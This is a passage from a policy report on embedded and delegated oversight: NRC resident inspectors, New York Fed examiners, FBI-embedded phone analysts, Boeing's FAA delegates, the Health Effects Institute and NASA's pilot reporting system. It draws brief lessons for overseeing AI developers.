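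Trust played a part, though little of this looks like capture in the sense of serving the company's interests. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. Both resident inspectors assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting in 2000, and FirstEnergy's records incorrectly indicated that it had.

Officials away from the plant made a separate mistake. In 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check their lids for cracked tubes by the end of the year, or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The agency drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to a mid-February shutdown instead. GAO's consultants found that the risk estimate behind this compromise was too low, and that even that estimate exceeded the level the agency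 generally accepted. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that finding, as ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reported.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, then its largest fine ever, and kept up extra inspections until 2009. It also improved inspectors' training and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. GAO complained in 2004 that the agency still had no plan for spotting early signs of decline, and one rule suggests the complaint was justified. Since 2005 the NRC has stressed that resident inspectors must not track trends in minor issues, and the 2025 manual chapter repeats the instruction. The rule presumably keeps inspectors' attention on serious matters, but at Davis-Besse the only alarming sign was a trend in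 minor readings.

### David Beim's report and Carmen Segarra's dismissal

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, why the Fed's supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Beim interviewed dozens of employees with no restrictions on his questions and found that examiners feared contradicting their superiors. Managers sought consensus at every level, which weakened findings as they moved up the hierarchy. Some of the "relationship managers" stationed in the banks controlled other examiners' access and shielded the banks from them. Staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and discussed them at length, but the meetings ended without anyone deciding what to do.

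One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused. In an interview, he attributed some of the deference to the ordinary wish to get along with people one sees every day, which is close to the cultural capture that Kwak described. The report was confidential until 2011, when the official inquiry into the crisis released it among hundreds of documents.

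Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, and to assess employees on their willingness to contradict their managers. He did not recommend removing examiners from the banks. According to Fortune (2014), the New York Fed later hired hundreds of examiners to work inside individual banks. Specialists in fields such as credit risk and legal compliance had previously visited when a relationship manager called them in. Now they also worked on site, and reported to both a manager in their own field and the senior New York Fed official at the bank.

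Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She was assigned to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance, and concluded that it did not. She and another examiner say that compliance specialists from the other banks agreed with her at a meeting in April 2012. Michael Silva, who led the Goldman team, then learned that the bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Two compliance experts consulted by ProPublica thought the code fell short of the guidance.

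Silva pressed Segarra to say that Goldman had a policy that needed improving. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but he did not accept. He fired her a week later, seven months after she started the job. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and told ProPublica that it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and pointed out that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, because the facts did not fit the law she sued under. Dudley later told senators that senior supervisors believed a policy existed,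 according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*.

Segarra chose what to record, and some colleagues found her abrasive, so the tapes are not a neutral sample of the New York Fed's work. Her superiors may also have been right about the policy, and an agency has to be able to overrule an examiner. More worryingly, Silva tried to change the finding before Segarra submitted it, which would have left no record of the disagreement. Three years earlier, Beim had described disagreements being smoothed over in this way, based on interviews unrelated to her case.

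The recordings also complicate the idea that Silva was too friendly to Goldman. In January 2012 Goldman told the New York Fed team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, two days before it closed. For a fee, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in Santander's Brazilian business, which would make Santander's finances look stronger. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep Goldman nervous about it. The New York Fed's general counsel restrained Silva, not wanting the New York Fed to claim powers it lacked.

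### Attempts to change bank supervision

In November 2014 the New York Fed said that the Federal Reserve's inspector general would study whether examiners were passing on everything they found. Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) reported that the inspector general had already concluded in October that the New York Fed missed opportunities to stop the "London whale" trading losses at JPMorgan Chase. At a Senate hearing in November, Beim recommended a longer cooling-off period for examiners. ProPublica reported that he wanted them to wait three years instead of one before working for a bank they had supervised.

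Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was moving some of its examiners out of the banks. It had invited a review by current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund. In December 2013 the reviewers recommended that the OCC move examiners who worked inside large banks to its own offices, as American Banker's *Examiners-in-Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reported. They also recommended a formal rotation process.

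The OCC agreed to move large-bank examiners to a different bank every five years in cities with several such banks, according to its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014). It agreed only in part to relocate examiners. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* describes a plan to reduce the number of examiners on site at big banks and assign top experts to reviews of risks across the industry. Seeing several banks lets a specialist compare them.

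### What proximity gave and what it cost

Working on site gave both agencies access and early warning. The residents at Davis-Besse knew about all the signs of leakage years before anyone found the cavity. Segarra obtained Goldman's internal policies, though it took months and two requests, and questioned the executive responsible for conflicts of interest about them in person. Regular contact also brought information that nobody had requested, such as the notice of the Santander deal.

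That contact can make examiners cautious. After questioning Goldman about the deal, one examiner said, "we don't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things". Banks must by law give the New York Fed the information it asks for, but examiners cannot ask about a deal they have never heard of, and the law does less to protect tips that a bank volunteers. An inspector at an AI company that shares information only by choice would have even more reason to be cautious.

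Keeping inspectors at a distance would not remove industry influence. In August 2019, nuclear industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fire. A manager stopped the work the same day. The industry objected to the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the experiments with essentially the same ones. The NRC Office of the Inspector General calculated that repeating the work cost the government about $377,000. The decision to stop came from senior managers, not a resident inspector, and they had met the industry without giving the public the notice that agency policy required.

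### Whether safeguards or industries explain the difference

The two programmes differed in several ways when Segarra worked at Goldman.

| | NRC resident inspectors | New York Fed examiners, about 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at one firm | Seven years at most | Usually a few years, by custom |
| Supervisor | Regional office | Senior official at the same bank, plus a manager in the examiner's field |
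| Contact with other firms | At least a week a year inspecting another site | Meetings with specialists from other banks |
| Publication of findings | Public inspection reports | Confidential by regulation |
| Power over the firm | Can order a plant to shut | Uncertain for deals that were legal but troubling |

The NRC's safeguards mostly protect against divided loyalty, but the residents' main problem at Davis-Besse was that they did not know what the signs meant. The agency also had no reliable way to pass the details to specialists who might have known. At the New York Fed, by contrast, Segarra was an expert in the subject, but her superiors blocked her finding. A rotation limit would not have helped much in either case. Better training and a direct line to specialists might have saved the reactor lid, and a right to file a dissent would have preserved Segarra's finding.

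The industries also differ in how precisely their problems can be measured. A reactor leak has a rate in gallons per minute and a legal limit, while the adequacy of a conflicts policy is a matter of judgement, which gives a manager more room to negotiate. Clear limits also have a drawback, since the NRC's one-gallon rule made a fourfold rise in leakage look acceptable. Secrecy is easier to justify in banking, because news that examiners are worried can cause depositors to withdraw their money, whereas publicity does not make a corroded reactor lid worse.

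Two cases, both famous because something went wrong, are not enough to show how much of the difference comes from the rules and how much from the industries. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because the cavity at Davis-Besse was visible damage, while nobody can say for certain whether softening a finding about Goldman did any harm.

### Longer tours and fewer inspection hours

The NRC has since loosened some of its safeguards, partly because it struggles to fill the posts. It raised the original five-year limit on postings to seven years for budget reasons (NRC, 1998), then to ten in September 2025 (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Hanson (2025) supported the increase to ten, arguing that requiring inspectors to move home every seven years makes it hard to recruit and keep them.

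In 2024 the NRC also began to allow repeat tours at the same plant with no posting elsewhere in between. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated one inspector who had served at a plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then taken a post at the operator's neighboring plant. The assignment broke no rule, but the agency had changed one manual without adjusting the seven-year limit in another.

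Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). The NRC's measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" got a red rating, the worst of three. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover in 2026.

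In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cuts by citing the industry's improved record since 2000 and the small number of problems that some inspections find. Each plant will keep two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the visiting regional teams' work, and the agency will document fewer findings of very low safety significance. The industry may well be safer than it was, but Davis-Besse also had only green ratings, the best available, from April 2000 until the cavity was discovered.

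The limit on inspectors' tours has gone from five years to seven to ten, so the NRC could test whether inspectors find fewer problems, or report them more gently, the longer they stay. The commissioners asked their staff to assess how the latest change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects objectivity.

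## Company employees doing government work: the FBI's phone team and Boeing's certifiers

An agency that lacks the people to search a company's records or check its products can ask the company's own employees to do it. These employees stay on the company's payroll while they act for the government, so they answer to two organizations with different interests. Starting in 2003, employees of three telephone companies worked inside a unit of the FBI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, lets Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft on its behalf. The telephone employees came to serve the FBI at the expense of their companies' customers, and some of the Boeing employees never told the FAA about safety problems they knew of.

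### How telephone analysts came to work at the FBI

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agents in the FBI's New York office needed the telephone records of the hijackers and their associates. One telephone company sent them a fraud analyst, who could search its records from a workstation in the FBI's building. The FBI then copied the arrangement at its headquarters, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). In 2003 and 2004 the FBI signed contracts with three telephone companies, whose names are still classified, and gave their employees desks in its new Communications Analysis Unit.

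The FBI wanted faster access to what the phone industry calls toll records, which list the numbers at each end of a call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. Records requested the usual way often arrived on paper, and FBI staff had to retype them. The on-site analysts could search their companies' databases immediately, supply results in a format the FBI's computers accepted, and take requests after hours.

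The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids telephone companies from giving customers' records to the government. In terrorism and espionage cases, the FBI could still obtain them with a national security letter, in which a senior official certified that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. An agent who wanted a letter needed approval from a supervisor, a deputy head of the field office and the office's lawyer before the head of the office signed it. A company could also volunteer records if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The Communications Analysis Unit had no authority to sign national security letters or open national security investigations, so a lawful request depended on paperwork from elsewhere in the FBI.

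### Exigent letters and "sneak peeks"

The New York agents at first served grand jury subpoenas, formal demands for evidence in a criminal case, which prosecutors in the same building could issue quickly. After the prosecutors moved out, agents began in November 2002 to give the company's analyst a form letter instead. It cited "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency, and stated that the FBI had already sent subpoenas to prosecutors for processing. The New York office did later serve the subpoenas. When some of its agents and one of the company's analysts transferred to headquarters, they brought the letter with them.

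At headquarters the statement about subpoenas was usually false, because nobody had asked for one. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. In many cases there was no emergency. Other FBI offices issued at least 76 more letters. One letter sought the records of reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* for a leak investigation, although the agent on the case had not told anyone it was urgent.

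FBI staff also asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers without sending a letter first, making the requests by e-mail, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes. In what both sides called a "sneak peek", a company analyst looked up a number and described the results, or let an FBI employee read the screen. One analyst estimated that he had done this about 300 times, nearly half of all the requests he received. A senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

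Nobody had to write down why a record was needed, and the requests became broad. Only 77 of the 722 letters gave a range of dates, and some agents took everything a company held on a phone number. Fine concluded that the FBI collected substantially more records than it would have through the proper process, including some irrelevant to the investigation.

The unit handled emergencies that the law's exception for immediate danger could have covered, including bomb threats, kidnappings and a terrorist plot to set off explosives. But Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, told investigators that he used exigent letters for "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention, whether or not anyone's life was at risk.

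### Why the analysts behaved as colleagues

The telephone employees shared an open office with the FBI staff. They had FBI e-mail accounts, attended the unit's meetings and went to its farewell drinks. One kept his messages in a folder called "TEAM USA", and one signed his e-mails as though he belonged to the unit. They seldom knew what a case was about and assumed counterterrorism requests were urgent. One told investigators that "it wasn't my place to police the police".

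They also took over some of the FBI's paperwork. One analyst put an icon on his computer desktop that generated an exigent letter for an agent to sign. An agent who signed 139 letters said that the analysts often gave them to him after he already had the records.

Each side assumed the practice was legal because the other seemed confident that it was. Rogers had learned of the letters from a company analyst, who told him that company and government lawyers had approved them. Agents who joined later assumed that the companies' lawyers had checked the wording. Another company's analyst accepted the letters because he trusted the agent who signed the first one and "the whole unit". Investigators never found out who had drafted or approved the original letter. Three agents said they had raised doubts with Rogers and that he told them to carry on, though he did not remember this.

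One analyst, who had long experience of handling subpoenas, did resist. When an FBI employee gave him an exigent letter on his second day, he refused it and asked for a national security letter. His supervisor at the telephone company told him to supply the records but make sure the legal papers followed. He kept a spreadsheet of the papers the FBI still owed him and sent reminders. In October 2006, on the advice of the company's lawyers, he began stamping each letter with a statement that the request involved danger of death or serious injury, and he released nothing until someone from the FBI had signed it. The stamp appears on 13 letters from the next four weeks. It may not have stopped any unjustified requests, but whoever signed it was personally vouching for the emergency.

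The analyst who trusted "the whole unit" had never handled subpoenas and did not consult his supervisors about the letters, so experience and contact with the employer probably explain much of the difference. Nobody else in the office had a strong reason to object, because the FBI got its records quickly and the companies got paid. The customers whose privacy the law protected did not know the arrangement existed. Kwak's account of regulators who adopt an industry's outlook through daily contact applies here in reverse, since the companies' staff adopted the agency's outlook. An AI developer would run the same risk if it gave an engineer posted to an intelligence agency the power to search users' conversations.

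### What the FBI changed

The FBI's lawyers learned about the exigent letters in late 2004 and did not stop their use. In 2006, after the Inspector General's staff started asking questions, counterterrorism officials issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already had, some for more than three years. The law does not allow retroactive letters, and several of these had other defects. Justice Department prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

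The FBI acted properly only after the Inspector General published a first report in March 2007. The FBI then banned exigent letters, trained its staff, and moved all the company employees out of its offices by January 2008. It also deleted the records for nearly 20% of the telephone numbers in the exigent letters and blanket letters.

The FBI changed the rules and the seating at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered more. Investigators from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought that friendly relations had helped the work and would have been unremarkable if the FBI had trained and supervised its staff. They also found that the only FBI lawyers who reviewed the companies' contracts before late 2006 were procurement specialists, who were unlikely to ask how requests would comply with privacy law. An easier safeguard than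 moving people out might have been a log of every request that someone outside the unit read each month. One analyst already kept such a log, and investigators later drew some of their best evidence about the sneak peeks from it.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The FAA has relied on company employees for more than 50 years. Under the current system, set up in 2005, it authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. During the development of the 737 MAX, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives; "delegates" is simpler. Boeing must show that a design meets the safety rules, the delegates judge whether it does, and the FAA reviews their work according to the risk involved before issuing a certificate.

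The FAA intended to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and to stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

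Boeing paid the delegates, and the unit's lead administrator was a Boeing vice-president. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in a review for 2012 that the new system had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving delegates, and that some FAA offices were not dealing with delegates who performed badly.

The FAA knew before it approved the MAX that the delegates' loyalties were a problem. Its investigators had found Boeing employees arguing for the company when they were supposed to represent the agency. At the end of 2015, Boeing settled 13 enforcement investigations, most of them about how slowly it corrected known faults, by paying $12 million and accepting the risk of $24 million more. It also agreed that the two most senior people in the unit "will not advocate" for the company. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits during the period when most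 of the violations occurred, so the fine gave it little reason to change.

### What the FAA did and did not hear about the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made it unstable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

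The committee identified four occasions when delegates had information the FAA needed, and found no sign that they had passed it on.

| Date | What delegates knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic" | Four delegates knew of the test; none is known to have told the FAA |
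| 2013 | Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact" | One delegate agreed to the plan |
| 2016 | Pilots might not cope with repeated activations, and false sensor readings might affect MCAS | One delegate raised this inside Boeing but not with the FAA |
| 2017–18 | An alert that should warn of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing was delivering | One delegate knew and did not inform the FAA |

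In 2015, a delegate also asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Delegates had therefore raised the main causes of both crashes years in advance. Their technical judgement was good, but nothing required them to report their doubts to the FAA, the agency they represented. The committee accepted that some of these failures to report broke no FAA rule.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its information was out of date. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. It also found that the FAA's own offices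 communicated poorly with one another about MCAS, so even a franker delegate might have told the wrong official. Signs of leakage at Davis-Besse had similarly failed to reach the right people inside the NRC.

The 2013 plan shows a weakness in the rule that the agency keeps novel work for itself. The rule works only if someone tells the agency what is novel, and Boeing wanted MCAS to look familiar because a new function might have required more pilot training. In terms of the model of biased communication, Boeing and the FAA had nearly the same goals for routine parts, where delegation does little harm, but quite different goals for MCAS. A government that reviewed only AI models with significantly new capabilities would have the same problem if the developer decided which models those were.

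### Undue pressure

Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Delegates who felt pressured may have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even a much smaller share would matter, because one delegate may be the only person who notices a flaw.

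FAA employees described pressure too. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff from February 2020, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49% did not believe it would deal with safety concerns. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787, a larger Boeing airliner. Boeing could still have appealed to FAA managers if the agency's engineers had done all the delegates' work.

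The committee called this regulatory capture, while Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. Both can be true, because an agency can follow rules that leave it dependent on the company. The committee itself treated a compliant but dangerous aircraft as proof that the rules needed to change.

### The case for delegation

The FAA and other defenders of delegation argue that the agency has too few staff to examine every part of every aircraft, and that a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. By 2018, employees of four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. US airlines also became much safer over these years. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in two decades, and only one passenger died between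 2010 and 2018. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, still cited this record to foreign regulators: "90 million flights, 7 billion passengers. We've had one fatality."

The argument about knowledge holds up well, because it was Boeing's delegates who asked about the single sensor. The argument about staff is a good reason to delegate routine checks, but not to let delegates' safety concerns stay within the company. The FAA could have required a copy of every concern without hiring many people to read them.

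The safety record is weaker evidence than Elwell implied. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and most of the airliners in service were designed before the 2005 system. Only a few new airliners had been certified under that system, and regulators grounded two of them, the MAX and the 787. Batteries on the 787 caught fire in 2013. US accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's own staff had missed the omission, so review by the agency can fail too.

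### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after China, Canada and the European Union had done so. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each new delegate, bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with delegates' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The disclosure requirement addresses the kind of concealment that surrounded MCAS. The law leaves delegates on the company's payroll, however. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect delegates, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings.

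A design is certified once for each model, but every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It had already given Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to run a unit of delegates.

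The FAA (2026) gave the task back to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026, after eight months in which the two sides reported comparable findings on aircraft quality. Alternating weeks between company and FAA inspectors is a sensible test, because a lenient company inspector should find fewer faults than an official on the same production line. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and may be less strict now that the comparison has ended. The FAA also published no figures with its announcement. And inspecting a finished aircraft against an approved design is much easier than judging whether new software is dangerous, which is where delegation failed on the MAX.

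Boeing's more recent problems have been in manufacturing rather than software. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that the cap had since risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47. FAA inspectors remain in the factories, and the agency says that returning the final checks to Boeing lets them look for defects earlier in production. They are also supposed to observe whether Boeing employees can report safety problems without fear of retribution.

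The FAA now keeps more of the certification work on new designs. In August 2026 it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, after doing or directly reviewing significant work on its flight controls, its safety analyses and how its crew would respond to warnings (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software, the pilot alerts and the engine's anti-ice system. The review took almost a decade, though some of that time went on design faults that Boeing had to fix. An agency that examined frontier AI models as closely would still need far more staff, or developers willing to wait.

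## Independent bodies in the middle: air pollution research, pilots' safety reports and METR

Boeing's delegates kept their most important doubts inside the company that paid them. An independent body formally works for neither side, but it still needs money, as well as information that belongs to someone else. The Health Effects Institute has met both needs since 1980 for research on vehicle exhaust, and NASA has met them since 1976 for pilots' reports of their own mistakes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, began an assessment inside Anthropic in August 2026 under terms that left the company in control of the evidence.

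### Why carmakers and their regulator pay for the same research

In the 1970s, vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disputed how much harm exhaust fumes did, and neither trusted studies the other had paid for. According to the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives spent 1978 and 1979 looking for a way to produce science that both sides could trust. They launched the institute in 1980. Its founding chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor fired for pursuing President Nixon over Watergate.

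Wikipedia's *Health Effects Institute* explains that the vehicle industry typically provides half of the institute's core funds and the EPA the other half. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) lists 24 car and engine manufacturers as contributors to the industry's share. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of the board. After that the sponsors lose most of their influence, because the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition. The Review Committee, which has different members, examines each finished study and writes a commentary on it. The institute publishes the results and the commentary together, whatever the results are.

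The split matters because scientists who chose a study and followed it for several years have a stake in its success, so reviewers who had no part in choosing it can more easily call it a failure. Publishing the reviewers' criticism alongside the results also makes it harder for a sponsor to dismiss a finding it dislikes, since the obvious objections are already in print with independent answers.

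HEI Energy, a sister programme that studies oil and gas development, chooses research in a similar way. A panel of specialists rates the applications for quality, and a research committee picks a set that fits together. The board then checks that the selection was fair and independent, but does not choose the winners itself.

Sponsors can still influence which questions the scientists think about. The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy lets it appoint sponsors' employees to groups that advise on matters such as new fuels, provided those groups don't select, oversee or review studies. This seems reasonable, because carmakers know which engines they will sell in ten years, and a committee that ignored them might study the wrong pollutants.

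The joint funding fits Guston's idea that a boundary organization stays neutral by answering to opposing authorities. If the carmakers withdrew, neither they nor the EPA could still cite the institute's research against the other.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and cancer society studies

The institute's best-known work concerned two studies it had not commissioned. Researchers at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. In 1995 a second team, using American Cancer Society data on about 550,000 adults, found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997 when it set the first US limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach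 deep into the lungs.

The limits threatened to cost industry a great deal, and companies and their allies in Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to release it because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Critics replied that nobody should have to obey a rule based on records that outsiders could not check. Harvard then asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

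The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and the data's owners gave it access to the confidential records. The team compared samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then recalculated the main results. It found mistakes, including some missing follow-up data in the Six Cities study. Correcting them barely changed the results. The excess death rate rose from 26% to 28% in the six cities and from 17% to 18% in the cancer society data.

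The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as local incomes and the supply of doctors. The link between fine particles and death remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the cancer society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal, was also linked to deaths, and including it in the models weakened the link for particles. The institute published the results in July 2000, with a commentary by a separate panel of reviewers.

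The EPA accepted the reanalysis and kept its limits, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2002. Many opponents did not give up, but they could no longer plausibly argue that an outside check would expose a serious error, and the argument shifted to what the link meant and who should see the data. The reanalysis satisfied people who wanted someone competent to look at the records, but not those who wanted to look for themselves. The House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the records in 2013. In January 2021 the agency adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not available for others to check, and a court threw it out weeks later.

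The institute has also had to correct its own research. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in popular statistical software had inflated the results of their large study of daily deaths in US cities, which they had done for the institute. The institute organised new analyses and published them in 2003. The estimated effect of particle pollution fell by about a third. The correction embarrassed the institute and helped the sponsors who preferred lower numbers, so publishing it is fairly good evidence that the institute follows its rule of publishing all results.

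The method is slow, as the National Academy of Sciences had already complained. The reanalysis appeared three years after the EPA set the limits it concerned. AI developers release several generations of models in three years, so officials deciding about one model could not use this method. They might use it to settle a longer dispute, such as whether a common type of safety test predicts real accidents.

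The other weak point is funding. The EPA describes the institute's plan for 2020 to 2025 on a page about its grant, so the government's half of the budget depends on periodic renewal by an agency whose leaders change with each president. Although sponsors cannot suppress a study, they can decline to fund later ones.

### How NASA came to collect pilots' confessions

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. Those pilots told their own company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines, as NASA (2021) explained in a presentation on the reporting system that followed.

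The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who took part. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for it and grants the immunity. Flying's *ASRS* describes NASA as a neutral third party.

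The system accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter describes an incident on a form. The part with the reporter's name and contact details is separate from the account of what happened.
2. Analysts with long experience of flying or air traffic control read it. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
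3. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to someone who can fix the problem, such as an FAA office or an airport. The alert does not identify the reporter, and NASA cannot order anyone to act on it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, as proof of filing, and removes names, companies and other identifying details from the account.
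6. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search.

NASA also draws on the reports for a monthly newsletter and for research, which it lists in an archived *program briefing* alongside the alerts.

The immunity is narrower than pilots sometimes assume. The FAA requires a report within 10 days of the incident. If it learns of the incident another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. It does not waive the penalty if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent to fly, or if the pilot had another violation in the previous five years. The FAA originally offered something closer to blanket immunity and restricted it in 1979. Pilots kept filing reports, which suggests that they will tolerate exceptions if they know them in advance.

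### What voluntary reports can and cannot show

Annual volume rose from about 3,000 reports to 32,000, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on improving the programme's alerts. The total had passed 1.3 million by May 2017 (NASA, 2017), an average of more than 31,000 a year since the programme began.

The number of safety reports pilots file does not measure how dangerous flying is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the database as a statistically valid sample, which it is not. More reports about an airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. The immunity for pilots who report probably skews the sample too, because a pilot gains most by reporting a mistake that the FAA may already have noticed.

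Anonymity also limits follow-up, because nobody can ask the reporter another question once NASA has returned the strip. The paper on alerts names immunity and confidentiality as the main obstacles to improving the alerts, but NASA could hardly drop either without losing the reports.

A warning in a database may also go unread. Late in 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, several US pilots filed reports about the aircraft, and one complained that its flight manual was badly inadequate. Journalists found the reports after the second crash. The incidents probably did not involve MCAS, the software behind both accidents, so reading the reports sooner might not have saved anyone. But the complaint about the manual was correct, and it had been available to the FAA for months.

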